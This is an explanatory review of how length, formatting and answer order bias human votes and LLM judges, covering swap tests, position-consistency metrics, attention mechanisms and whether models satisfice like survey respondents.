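Randomizing the sides does not control for length, because a model that writes long answers does so on either side. In Showdown, an answer that was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, while one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The figures do not add up to 100% because ties count separately.

Scale AI tries to separate such features from the models' other strengths by including the differences in length, number of formatting elements and loading time in its formula. People tended to prefer longer answers, richer formatting and, more surprisingly, answers that took longer to load. The table shows how some models' ranks changed when Scale AI controlled for each feature.

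| Model | No controls | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and fell when Scale AI controlled for length. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text, and it rose when Scale AI controlled for formatting.

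Loading time is harder to interpret. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of more thorough thinking. But models that think for longer may also give better answers, and long answers take longer to load. Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) fell from second to seventh when Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, but only to third with all three controls. This suggests that part of the apparent effect of loading time came from the other features.

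In the code completion study, the software waited until both completions were ready before showing them, so the programmers could not see which model was slower. Their votes were still slightly less favorable to slower models. This can't have been a reaction to the wait, so it must reflect chance or something else about those models. The link between waiting and winning in Showdown could have a similar explanation.

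Arena introduced its own style controls in 2024, for length and for the number of headers, bold passages and lists. It divides the difference in length by the combined length of both answers, so a gap between 20 and 40 tokens counts for much more than one between 500 and 520. Of these features, length had the largest effect. With the controls applied, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emoji and emotional tone to the controls.

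Style also helps predict the winner when the models are about equally strong. Liu predicted votes from 11 features of the text, such as word count and formatting, without using its meaning. The area under the ROC curve was 0.656 across all votes and 0.585 for models with similar win rates, where 0.5 is chance. For the similar models, the importance of word count fell by 76%, which suggests that much of its apparent effect came from stronger models writing longer answers.

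A preference for longer answers need not be satisficing, and a voter who wanted to save effort might even prefer the shorter one. Unlike a randomly assigned side of the screen, length can be related to quality. A longer answer may include a needed step, a useful example or an important exception, so someone who reads both answers carefully could have good reason to prefer it. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length influenced judge models by changing the amount of information in an answer, and the same could be true of people.

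Some voters may treat length as a sign of quality without checking what the extra text contains. Wu and Aji found that crowd workers did little fact-checking, and that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A vote for the longer answer doesn't show whether the voter valued the added content or just took length as a sign of quality. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding text that repeats what an answer already contains and testing whether people still prefer the longer version.

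Style controls do not make this distinction either. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that their analysis is observational, and that a step-by-step explanation could make an answer both longer and better. If it does, controlling for length removes some of the credit the model deserves. But if developers train on the votes without correcting for length, a reward model can learn to reward length for its own sake. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biasing less than 1% of the training data toward a format was enough to significantly bias a reward model.

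## Swap tests of model judges

*Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (Wang et al., 2023) and the paper that introduced MT-Bench (Zheng et al., 2023) both found that judge models' verdicts often depended on the order of the two answers, usually favoring the first. Wang et al. also found that swapping the answers changed the verdict more often when the two had similar scores.

Early studies typically asked for one verdict per order, so they could not measure how much of the change between orders was noise. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) also repeated some comparisons in the same order to measure this. Its main study covers 15 judges and 22 tasks. In the eight tasks from MT-Bench, judges compared answers from 30 chat models with those of Vicuna-13B, an early open model. In the 14 tasks from DevBench, a software development benchmark, they compared ten models' designs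 with a human's. Each judge received 2,400 MT-Bench pairs and 1,120 DevBench pairs in both orders. This makes about 106,000 verdicts across the 15 judges, so the published total of more than 150,000 presumably includes the repeated trials and seven extra open models in an appendix.

### Three measures from one table

Suppose a judge compares two answers, X and Y, to each of five questions. It judges each pair three times with X first and once with Y first, and must choose a winner each time.

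| Pair | X first, trial 1 | X first, trial 2 | X first, trial 3 | Y first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | X | X |
| 2 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 3 | X | X | X | Y |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | X |
| 5 | Y | Y | X | X |

Repetition stability is the share of identical trials that gave the most common verdict, averaged over the pairs. The judge gave the same verdict in every trial for four pairs and split two to one on the fifth, so its stability is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2/3) / 5 = 0.93.

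Position consistency compares one verdict from each order. The judge chose the same answer in trial 1 and the last column only for pairs 1 and 2, so its position consistency is 2/5 = 0.40.

Preference fairness shows which position the judge favored on the inconsistent pairs. On pair 3 it chose the first position twice, and on pairs 4 and 5 the second position twice. Let p be the number of first-position pairs and r the number of second-position pairs. Shi and colleagues calculate

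raw score = r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p)

and rescale the result to run from −1 (always the first position) to 1 (always the second). Here the raw score is 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 on a scale from −5 to 5, so preference fairness is 0.2.

The raw score simplifies to r − p. Preference fairness is therefore the share of pairs on which the judge chose the second position twice, minus the share on which it chose the first twice. As in a split ballot, opposite effects can cancel out, so a score of zero does not rule out an influence of order.

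With two options and three trials, a judge that guesses at random has an average repetition stability of 0.75, so a score of 0.85 is only 0.10 above chance. To estimate the share of pairs that noise alone would make inconsistent, subtract the stability from 1 and double the result. A stability of 0.97 implies about 6%.

### Differences between judges and tasks

The table shows the results for seven of the judges, including two from the appendix.

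| Judge | MT-Bench stability | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench fairness | DevBench stability | DevBench consistency | DevBench fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
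| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.55 | −0.21 | 0.93 | 0.54 | −0.45 |

GPT-4 was inconsistent on 18% of MT-Bench pairs, about three times the 6% expected from its repetition stability, so noise does not explain these results. Order apparently changed many of its verdicts, toward the first answer on some pairs and toward the second on others, which would explain why its fairness score was close to zero. The comparison with 6% is approximate, because Shi and colleagues measured stability on a small sample of three questions per task and four models' answers.

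The same judge can behave very differently on another task. Llama 4 Scout was reasonably consistent on MT-Bench, but on DevBench it chose the second design in both orders on 88% of pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored neither position overall on MT-Bench but clearly favored the second on DevBench. The subject matter may not be the only reason for the contrast, because the prompts also differed between the benchmarks. Only one of them allowed ties, and the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about which.

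Shi and colleagues calculated consistency from valid verdicts only. This makes little difference for most judges, but Gemini 1.5 Flash failed to return a usable verdict on 96% of DevBench comparisons, so its consistency score of 0.92 on that benchmark rests on too few verdicts to be informative.

Four judges also chose the best of three answers on MT-Bench, with each answer appearing once in every position. Consistency was lower than with two answers, falling from 0.76 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and from 0.70 to 0.34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Part of any such drop occurs because consistency by chance is less likely with three answers. A judge choosing at random would pick the same answer in all three orders one time in nine, compared with half the time for two answers in both orders.

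### Close pairs

Every judge was more consistent when one model was much better than the other. Shi and colleagues measured this quality gap as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, counting ties and inconsistent pairs as half a win. In a regression on the MT-Bench data, the quality gap explained about as much of the variation in consistency as the judge's identity did, while answer length explained almost none. On DevBench, the judge's identity mattered far more than the gap.

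Some of this relationship follows from how the quality gap is defined. Because an inconsistent pair counts as half a win, a model can reach a 90% win rate only if the judge consistently prefers it on at least 80% of pairs. A judge that follows position on most pairs will make every model look about equally good. A fairer test would measure quality separately, for example with human ratings.

Evidence from summaries is less clear. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* compared pairs on which a judge chose the same position in both orders with pairs on which it chose the same summary in both orders. Average text similarity was 0.876 in the first group and 0.868 in the second, a negligible difference. But similarly worded summaries can differ in quality, for instance if one gets a number wrong, and nearly all the pairs in this study were very similar.

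If position mostly decides close pairs, a judge's inconsistency may distort rankings less than a low consistency score suggests. *Pair Difficulty Matters* argues that the comparisons causing most of the inconsistency often matter least for ranking systems. This is more reassuring for a leaderboard with large gaps between systems than for a developer choosing between two versions of the same model, where most pairs may be close.

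### Repeating one order measures only noise

A judge's verdict depends on its preference between the answers and on any advantage it gives to a position. Let q be the judge's preference for answer X over answer Y, and b the advantage of being first, both in log-odds. Then

log-odds that X wins when X is first = q + b

log-odds that X wins when Y is first = q − b

If a developer shows X first 1,000 times and X wins 80% of the verdicts, q + b is about 1.39. The judge may strongly prefer X and ignore position (q = 1.39, b = 0), or it may rate the answers equally and favor whichever comes first (q = 0, b = 1.39). More trials in the same order would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate q from b.

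A set of trials in the other order separates q from b. If X wins 60% of the time when it comes second, q − b is 0.41. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives q = 0.90 and b = 0.49, so this judge prefers X and also favors the first position. *BayesJudge* includes a formal proof that trials in both orders separate q from b, assuming the judge's position advantage is the same for every pair.

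A judge can give consistent verdicts on repeated runs and still be strongly affected by the order of the answers. Llama 4 Scout's repetition stability of 0.98 on DevBench was among the highest in the study, but its position consistency of 0.12 was the lowest. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found the same combination in a test of 21 judges on MT-Bench. Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement between repeated runs, 0.992, among the 16 judges tested for it. It also had the largest position bias, with its share of verdicts for the first-listed answer 19.2 percentage points from 50%.

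*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how much judges' verdicts vary when the same comparison is repeated. For each of 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on that question. This noise was concentrated in a minority of questions, and the median question had a rate of 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. Setting the temperature (the randomness in the model's choice of words) to zero reduced the averages to 2.8% and 7.9%, respectively.

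On average, a majority vote over 11 trials matched the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. But the 50-trial verdict may be wrong, since voting does not remove a position effect if all the trials use the same order.

The study's own evidence of a position effect is weak. GPT-4o-mini mostly chose answer A on 21 of the 29 questions, which the paper interprets as a preference for the first answer. However, GPT-4o-mini also wrote every answer A, while GPT-4o wrote every answer B. The paper describes the order as randomized across trials, in which case a preference for A cannot simply be a preference for the first position. If A did always come first, the effect of position cannot be separated from that of authorship, and the judge may have favored its own model's writing, as the paper acknowledges.

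The paper also counts 24 of the 29 questions as showing significant position bias, because one verdict clearly outnumbered the other. But this test would also count a judge that reliably picked the better answer as biased. And if the order really was random, the 13.6% includes any changes caused by order as well as noise.

### One judge, several biases

*BayesJudge* estimated the position advantage for three judges from 1,000 pairs of news summaries. When two summaries are equally good and the judge does not call a tie, the estimates imply that Claude Haiku 4.5 picks the one shown second about 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini about 76%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 55%. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is compatible with no position effect.

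The raw counts given earlier for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash show the same contrast. GPT-4o-mini had 329 unstable comparisons, of which 273 favored the second position, 27 the first and 29 neither. These counts leave out ties and comparisons with the same verdict in both orders, and the table does not give the total number of comparisons. If each judge made all 1,000 comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 was unstable on 91% of them, GPT-4o-mini on 33% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 14%. The researchers queried each judge at temperature zero, which reduces noise but does not measure how much remains.

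Claude Haiku 4.5 is not always a badly biased judge. In the MT-Bench test by Norman and colleagues, its share of verdicts for the first-listed answer was only 4.1 points away from 50%. That study used a different prompt and 2,391 comparisons of chat answers. Opposite effects on different pairs can cancel out in the study's measure, and if ties count in the total, a judge that favors neither position could score above zero by declaring many ties.

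The layout of the prompt may explain some of these differences. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* tested four judges on 1,200 pairs of summaries, with the original news article either before or after the two summaries. The judges had to choose a winner, so there were no ties to exclude. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge chose the same position again after the summaries were swapped.

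| Judge | Article before: first twice | Article before: second twice | Article after: first twice | Article after: second twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favored the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favored the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when the article came after them. A judge can therefore prefer the first answer with one prompt but not with another.

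Small changes in wording can also change which position a judge favors. When the article came last and GPT-4o-mini had to pick a winner, it chose the first summary 37.2% of the time. When the researchers also let it call the summaries equal, it did so in only 0.5% of verdicts, but it chose the first summary 59.5% of the time.

Long answers can produce even larger effects. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders on 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset. Random choice would produce about 50%, so the judge must often have been following position. *LLMAdBench* found that eight judges of advertising in chatbot answers gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31.4% of the time on average, and the best judge did so 24.4% of the time. Both inconsistency rates include changes between a tie and a preference.

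### Newer judges and longer reasoning

Norman and colleagues found almost no overall lean in some recent judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, which was 0.4 points from an even split. But GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away, further than the much older GPT-4o at 4.5. The researchers turned off built-in reasoning in the models that had it, so the results do not show how those judges behave when they reason before answering.

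Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested more recent judges with reasoning turned on. They took 1,858 experiment designs from published machine learning papers and edited each one to introduce a serious flaw, typically changing about 2% of the text. The judge had to pick the sounder of the two versions. These comparisons have a right answer, unlike most comparisons of chat answers, although a human check suggests that about 14% of the items are invalid.

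Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did best. They were correct in 86–88% of individual verdicts, but in both orders on only 78–79% of pairs. When a judge was right in just one order, it had chosen the same position twice, so order decided its verdicts. The share of such pairs is twice the gap between the two accuracy figures, or roughly one in six for these two judges. Claude Opus 4.6 was correct in 66% of verdicts and in both orders on 43% of pairs, so order decided about 46% of its pairs. The inconsistent judges usually favored the design shown first.

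These rates are higher than a developer should expect in ordinary use, because the researchers removed items that several models had solved in both orders. Fable 5 also declined to answer 7.8% of the items, and its headline score uses Opus 5's answers for those. Still, Opus 4.6 showed a large order effect on a harder task even though it had almost no overall lean on MT-Bench.

A judge that was right in only one order was usually not just guessing. Another model read the explanations for those correct verdicts and found that Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw in 92% of them. In one example, a judge called a design's exclusion of failed cases a red flag in one order and praised it in the other. This check is limited because the two designs differed in only a few words, so any explanation would tend to discuss those words, whether or not they determined the choice.

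Order affected the reasoning even when it did not change the verdict. On pairs they judged correctly in both orders, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and several other models wrote longer reasoning when the sound design came second, and several were also less confident.

These results show that reasoning does not eliminate order effects. The study did not test whether reasoning reduces them, because it did not run the same judges with reasoning turned off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judges with and without reasoning. On difficult chat questions, judges were 5 to 12 points more consistent with reasoning, depending on which bias the researchers tested.

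*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that explaining their reasoning before making economic choices increased the estimated position bias in three of four small models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63. In the fourth model, Qwen 3 8B, the bias changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. Reasoning also generally made the choices less random, so the larger estimates may partly reflect more decisive answers rather than a greater influence of position. Choosing between economic options also differs from judging two texts.

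Together, the studies suggest that reasoning often helps a judge when it leads the judge to compare the answers, but it can also justify a choice that position has already influenced. A developer can't assume that a longer explanation makes a swap test unnecessary.

### How order enters a model's verdict

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses a mechanism called attention to build a representation of each token by combining information from other tokens, weighting some more than others. It repeats this over many layers, then uses the result to predict the next token, such as the "A" or "B" of a verdict.

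Most judge models use causal attention, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The model can therefore use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. The influence of early tokens on later ones can also build up from layer to layer. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) argues that causal attention generally favors distant content for this reason. The first few tokens of a prompt often receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning, a phenomenon called an attention sink.

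Position encoding works in the opposite direction. Many models use rotary position embedding to represent how far apart two tokens are. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) explains that this method tends to reduce attention as the distance grows. The model writes its verdict at the end of the prompt, so the second answer is usually closer to the verdict and may receive more weight.

The two influences can combine in different ways, which may help explain why some judges favor the first answer and others the second. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyzes the combination mathematically, treating attention as a network of paths along which information travels. The analysis shows how the architecture could produce a preference, but it does not predict which answer a particular judge will favor.

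Training may also introduce position preferences. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models consistently favored the last option, especially on questions of human preference. The paper suggests that these models treat later text as more like a conclusion because they learn from examples in which a long chain of reasoning leads to a final answer. However, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a specialized reasoning model, showed a similar pattern.

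Researchers have tested some of these explanations by changing the model itself. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* introduces PINE, a method that alters both causal attention and position encoding so that the model treats competing texts equally, and applies it to judging among other tasks. Removing both sources of order information should remove the position effect almost by definition, because the model then has no information about which answer came first. The result therefore confirms how order information enters the model, but it does not show how much each source contributes or why training led a judge to favor one position.

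*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) reports a more specific test, in which researchers changed the causal attention in earlier layers and observed how attention shifted in later ones. They traced part of the effect to a few internal values that rise or fall steadily with a token's position. The published evidence for this mechanism comes from tasks that require finding a fact in a long text, where models pay more attention to the beginning and end than to the middle. The mechanism may not apply in the same way to a judge comparing only two answers.

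The training explanation has had only an indirect test, which changed the prompt rather than the training. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* reports that DeepSeek models were sensitive to a phrase that mimics pausing to think ("wait, wait, wait...") inserted between the options. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on examples with different structures and then compare their swap test results.

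None of these explanations fully accounts for the preference for whichever summary is next to the article. Position encoding might contribute, since the model could carry more information between texts that are close together, but the researchers did not examine the models' internals to check. Outside researchers can't check this in closed judges such as Claude and GPT-5-mini, because changing a model's attention requires access to its internals.

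In a standard swap test, the answer that moves from first to second usually also changes its label from A to B, so a bias toward the letter A would look like a bias toward the first position. Researchers can separate the two biases by swapping the labels without moving the answers.

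## Choosing between résumés and colors: do models satisfice?

A swap test can show that a model favors a position, but not why. Satisficing theory is one explanation for order effects in people, and researchers can also test its predictions in models. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) is a useful test case because it varied the quality of the options. The models in the study tended to favor the first option when all the options were good and a later one when they were poor.

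### Four levels of quality

Yin and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B two tasks. In one, the model chose the best color for a child's room. In the other, it acted as a hiring manager and chose the strongest candidate for a job as a mechanical engineer, nurse, journalist or real estate agent. The models had to answer with only a color or a name, so they could not reason in writing first.

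The options came in four levels of quality. For each level, from "Ideal" to "Harsh", each model listed colors that it rated as comparable. GPT-4o-mini's Ideal colors included Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue, and its Harsh ones included Onyx and Obsidian. GPT-4o-mini also wrote all the résumés, from "Best" to "Weak". Yin and colleagues checked the levels by confirming that options usually beat those from the next level down.

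They then compared options within each level, showing each pair equally often in each order. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the first option at a temperature of one. Without a position effect, every figure would be close to 50. The last row comes from a repeat of the color task with a more capable model.

| Task and model | Highest quality | Second level | Third level | Lowest quality |
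|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Résumés, Claude 3 Haiku | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Résumés, Llama 3 8B | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |
| Colors, GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
| Colors, Claude 3 Haiku | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Colors, Llama 3 8B | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Colors, Claude 4 Sonnet | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

Every model favored the first option at the highest level and the second option at the lowest, but the switch came at different points.

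The size of these effects is a poor guide to their size in ordinary comparisons, because Yin and colleagues chose pairs in which neither option won consistently. When a model's answers barely vary, as at a temperature of zero, these are pairs where the model chooses by position. The selection did not determine which position the model would favor, so the switch in favored position is better evidence than the size of the effects.

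The color results also come from only one pair per level for each model. Asking about the same pair 100 times gives a precise estimate for that pair, but not for other plain or harsh colors. The résumé results are somewhat broader, with a pair for each of the four professions.

Position mattered more than the candidate's gender. GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favored position 93.6% of the time when both candidates had the same gender, and 92.8% of the time when their genders differed. Claude 3 Haiku also chose some names more often than others. It chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 64% of 128 comparisons, although the two names appeared equally often with each résumé.

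### The middle of three

Yin and colleagues also showed the models three options at a time, in all six possible orders. The models again favored the first option at the highest quality level. At lower levels, GPT-4o-mini often favored the middle one, choosing it 83% of the time for Plain colors and 82% to 92% of the time for the three lower levels of résumés. Claude 3 Haiku chose the middle option 69% of the time for Harsh colors. Llama 3 8B sometimes chose the middle option least often. For Fair colors, it chose the first option 40% of the time, the middle one 10% and the last one 49%.

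Yin and colleagues call the preference for the middle option a centrality bias and believe nobody had documented it before in people or models.

### Robust, fragile and indifferent

An order effect may only break a tie, or it may lead a model to choose an option that it otherwise likes less. To distinguish the two, Yin and colleagues compared choices at temperatures of zero and one and sorted each pair into one of three categories:

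- **Robust preference:** the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature zero, and also picks it more than half the time at temperature one.
- **Fragile preference:** the model follows position at temperature zero, so each option wins half the time, but it picks one option more often at temperature one.
- **Indifference:** the model follows position at temperature zero and splits its choices evenly at temperature one.

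In their example, a model values color A at 5 and color B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature zero the first color always wins, because 5.2 beats 5.1 and 5.3 beats 5, and this hides the model's preference for B. With random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 added to the first color's value, B wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, or 62.5% averaged over both orders.

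Yin and colleagues made 600 comparisons for each of 24 pairs and found a significant preference in eight of the 12 color pairs and five of the 12 résumé pairs. The color tests appear to be one-sided, and two-sided tests would leave seven significant color pairs. Most of the preferences were weak, but Llama 3 8B chose Hot Pink over Burgundy 65% of the time and one Mediocre résumé over another 66% of the time. At temperature zero, order could therefore make the model pick the option it had chosen less often. No person judged which option was better, so the model's own choices are the only evidence that this option was worse.

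Whether a pair is classed as a fragile preference or as indifference depends partly on the number of comparisons. With 600 comparisons, an option needs about 54% of the choices for the preference to be significant. A larger sample would probably move some pairs from indifferent to fragile, because exact ties are rare.

The method also fails when the position effect is too strong. Claude 3 Haiku chose the second of two Weak résumés every time, even at temperature one. Each résumé then wins exactly half the comparisons, whether the model is indifferent or has a preference that the noise was too small to reveal.

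### What a simple satisficer would choose

The simplest form of satisficing is to take the first acceptable option. Suppose a rater considers the options in order, finds each one acceptable with probability p, and settles for the last if none of the earlier ones is acceptable. With two options, the rater picks the first with probability p. The rater therefore tends to pick the first option when both are good and p is high (primacy), and the second when both are poor and p is low (recency).

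This rule reproduces the switch in *Fragile Preferences*. But two options can't test it properly, because some value of p will fit any result. Three options provide a better test, since the rule then predicts

first = p

middle = (1 − p) × p

last = (1 − p) × (1 − p)

The first option's share of choices gives p, which determines the predicted shares for the other two. The table compares these predictions with GPT-4o-mini's color choices.

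| Level | Observed: first / middle / last (%) | Predicted: first / middle / last (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 81 / 16 / 3 | 81 / 15 / 4 |
| Fair | 55 / 31 / 14 | 55 / 25 / 20 |
| Plain | 3 / 83 / 14 | 3 / 3 / 94 |
| Harsh | 5 / 31 / 64 | 5 / 5 / 90 |

The satisficing rule fits the Ideal colors almost perfectly. It also fits GPT-4o-mini's choices among the Best résumés, which were 90%, 9% and 1% for the first, second and third positions. But it fails badly for Plain colors. Under the rule, the middle option can get at most 25% of the choices if all the options are equally acceptable, and at most a third if they differ and every order appears equally often. A rater whose standard changes after seeing the first option could favor the middle one, but that adds an assumption to the rule.

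Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may instead compare options with a standard it learned in training, overrating those above it and underrating those below it. If this exaggeration is greatest for the first option, it would produce primacy among good options and recency among poor ones without any saving of effort. They acknowledge that this explanation does not clearly account for the preference for the middle either.

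### Difficulty, ability and motivation

Satisficing theory also predicts that order effects grow as the task gets harder. Swap tests found larger effects on close pairs, but this can't confirm the prediction because a fixed position preference would produce the same result.

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked at uncertainty more directly. They gave nine models, mostly versions of Llama 2, survey questions in original and altered forms, including 271 with the answer options reversed. People who are less sure of their opinions tend to be more affected by such changes. The models were no more likely to show significant effects when they were less certain of their original answers, which counts against the prediction, at least for these older models.

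Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, found some evidence that models satisfice. Three sizes of Llama 3.1 sorted 816 biomedical papers by whether their main contribution was a new finding, a technical advance or an interesting hypothesis. Li then changed the order of the options or reversed the question. The models generally changed their answers most often for interesting hypotheses, the rarest category. This category may be harder to judge, but it is also vaguer and contained only 62 papers.

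Order effects should also shrink as ability grows. In Li's study, the smallest model (8 billion parameters) changed between 10.5% and 25.4% of its labels, depending on the alteration, while the largest (405 billion) changed a little over 5% on average. *Utility Engineering* (2025) likewise found that order effects became rarer in larger models.

Greater ability often seems to reduce order effects, but not reliably. Tjuatja and colleagues found no steady trend across three sizes of Llama 2. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) measured how much the order of the available scores influenced judge models. Position preference was weaker in the larger of two GPT-OSS models but stronger in the larger of two Gemma 3 models. Claude 4 Sonnet's color choices were an average of 42 points from an even split, compared with 31 for Claude 3 Haiku, although the two models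 judged different colors.

There is no direct evidence on whether motivation reduces order effects in models. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, added short messages to tasks given to five models. When a message described the task as futile or meaningless, the models wrote less and a judge model rated their effort and performance lower. Messages meant to motivate the models, such as a promised reward of $1,000, had mixed effects. But the futility message included the phrase "no point in trying hard", so the models may have been following an instruction.

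Nahum and colleagues randomized the order of the options when models chose between tasks, but did not report whether order affected the choices. A swap test could easily include their messages to find out whether discouragement makes order effects larger. In the closest existing result, telling judges to ignore the order of the scores reduced Xu and colleagues' measure of position preference by only about 1%, but that instruction did not ask the judges to work harder.

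There also appears to be no published experiment on fatigue, that is, on whether a model's position effect grows over a long series of comparisons in the same conversation.

### The case for comparing models with survey respondents

Li argues that a model, like an inattentive respondent, can give an adequate answer by relying on superficial cues. Satisficing in this sense describes behavior, so it doesn't matter whether the model gets bored. The comparison is useful because checks designed for surveys also work on models. Li changed the order of the options and also asked the models what was *not* a paper's main contribution. Their answers to that question often contradicted their original labels.

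A contradiction does not show that a model avoided effort, because a question with "not" in it is harder to answer and the model may have tried and failed. Among interesting hypotheses, the labels that changed were also often more accurate than those that stayed the same.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports behavior closer to satisficing, and uses that term for it. In a simulated market, AI agents looking for restaurants and contractors on behalf of customers accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third. The agents could accept an offer without waiting for others, so stopping early saved them steps. When identical businesses appeared together in a list of search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little preference for any position. This contrast suggests that the agents were stopping early, not just favoring whatever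 came first. Stopping early is sensible if later offers are unlikely to be better.

### The case against

A model that chooses between two colors with a one-word answer has no similar way to save effort. It processes every token of the prompt before answering and uses about the same amount of computation whichever color it picks. It may use some of the text poorly, for example because of how attention works, but it doesn't stop reading once an option seems good enough, as a person might. Reasoning models are a partial exception because they can vary how much they write before answering.

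Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models for five biases in answering survey questions, and none matched the human pattern on all five. All nine changed their answers significantly in response to typos or scrambled letters, which have little effect on people.

Order can affect people and models by very different amounts. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) examined questions to which a GPT model had given the same answer in nearly every run. After the options were reversed, the model gave a third of these answers in fewer than 90% of runs. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing answer scales moved a small model's average answer by about a fifth of the scale's length, while the effect in people is generally modest.

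*Utility Engineering* also suggests that models choose by position to express indifference when they have to pick an option. In its tests, averaging a model's choices over both orders made its other choices easier to predict. But averaging would also help if position were an unwanted bias, so this doesn't show that models learned to use position as a signal. Yin and colleagues also found fragile preferences, where some models followed position even when they had a preference, which counts against indifference as a complete explanation.

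On balance, satisficing plausibly describes an agent that stops searching early, but it is a weak explanation for a one-word choice between two options already in the prompt. The survey checks are still useful because they detect unstable answers, whatever the cause.

### Varying effort with the options held fixed

Researchers could test the explanation by changing how much a model reasons while keeping the options the same. They would have to assign the amount of reasoning themselves, because comparing answers that happened to have long and short reasoning can mislead. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to estimate quantities and found that longer reasoning usually went with less bias. But most models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that their values disfavored, so where the first estimate fell may have caused both. Order can create a similar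 problem, because it changed how long several models reasoned in the tests by Ebadian and colleagues.

In a suitable experiment, researchers would show a model pairs of AI answers with known differences in quality, many times in both orders, and randomly set its reasoning effort to none, low, medium or high. As in the swap tests, they could estimate the model's preference between the answers (q) and its position advantage (b). If limited effort causes the order effect, b should shrink as effort increases, especially for difficult pairs, but if the model has a fixed preference for one position, b should stay about the same. Longer reasoning can also make choices more decisive, which would increase both q and b, so researchers should also compare b with q.

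Extra computation may help a model that was already choosing as well as it could, so a smaller position effect at high effort would not prove satisficing. Researchers could therefore add discouraging messages while keeping the amount of reasoning constant. They could also reveal the answers one at a time and penalize the model for seeing the next one. A satisficer should accept an early answer more often as the penalty increases.

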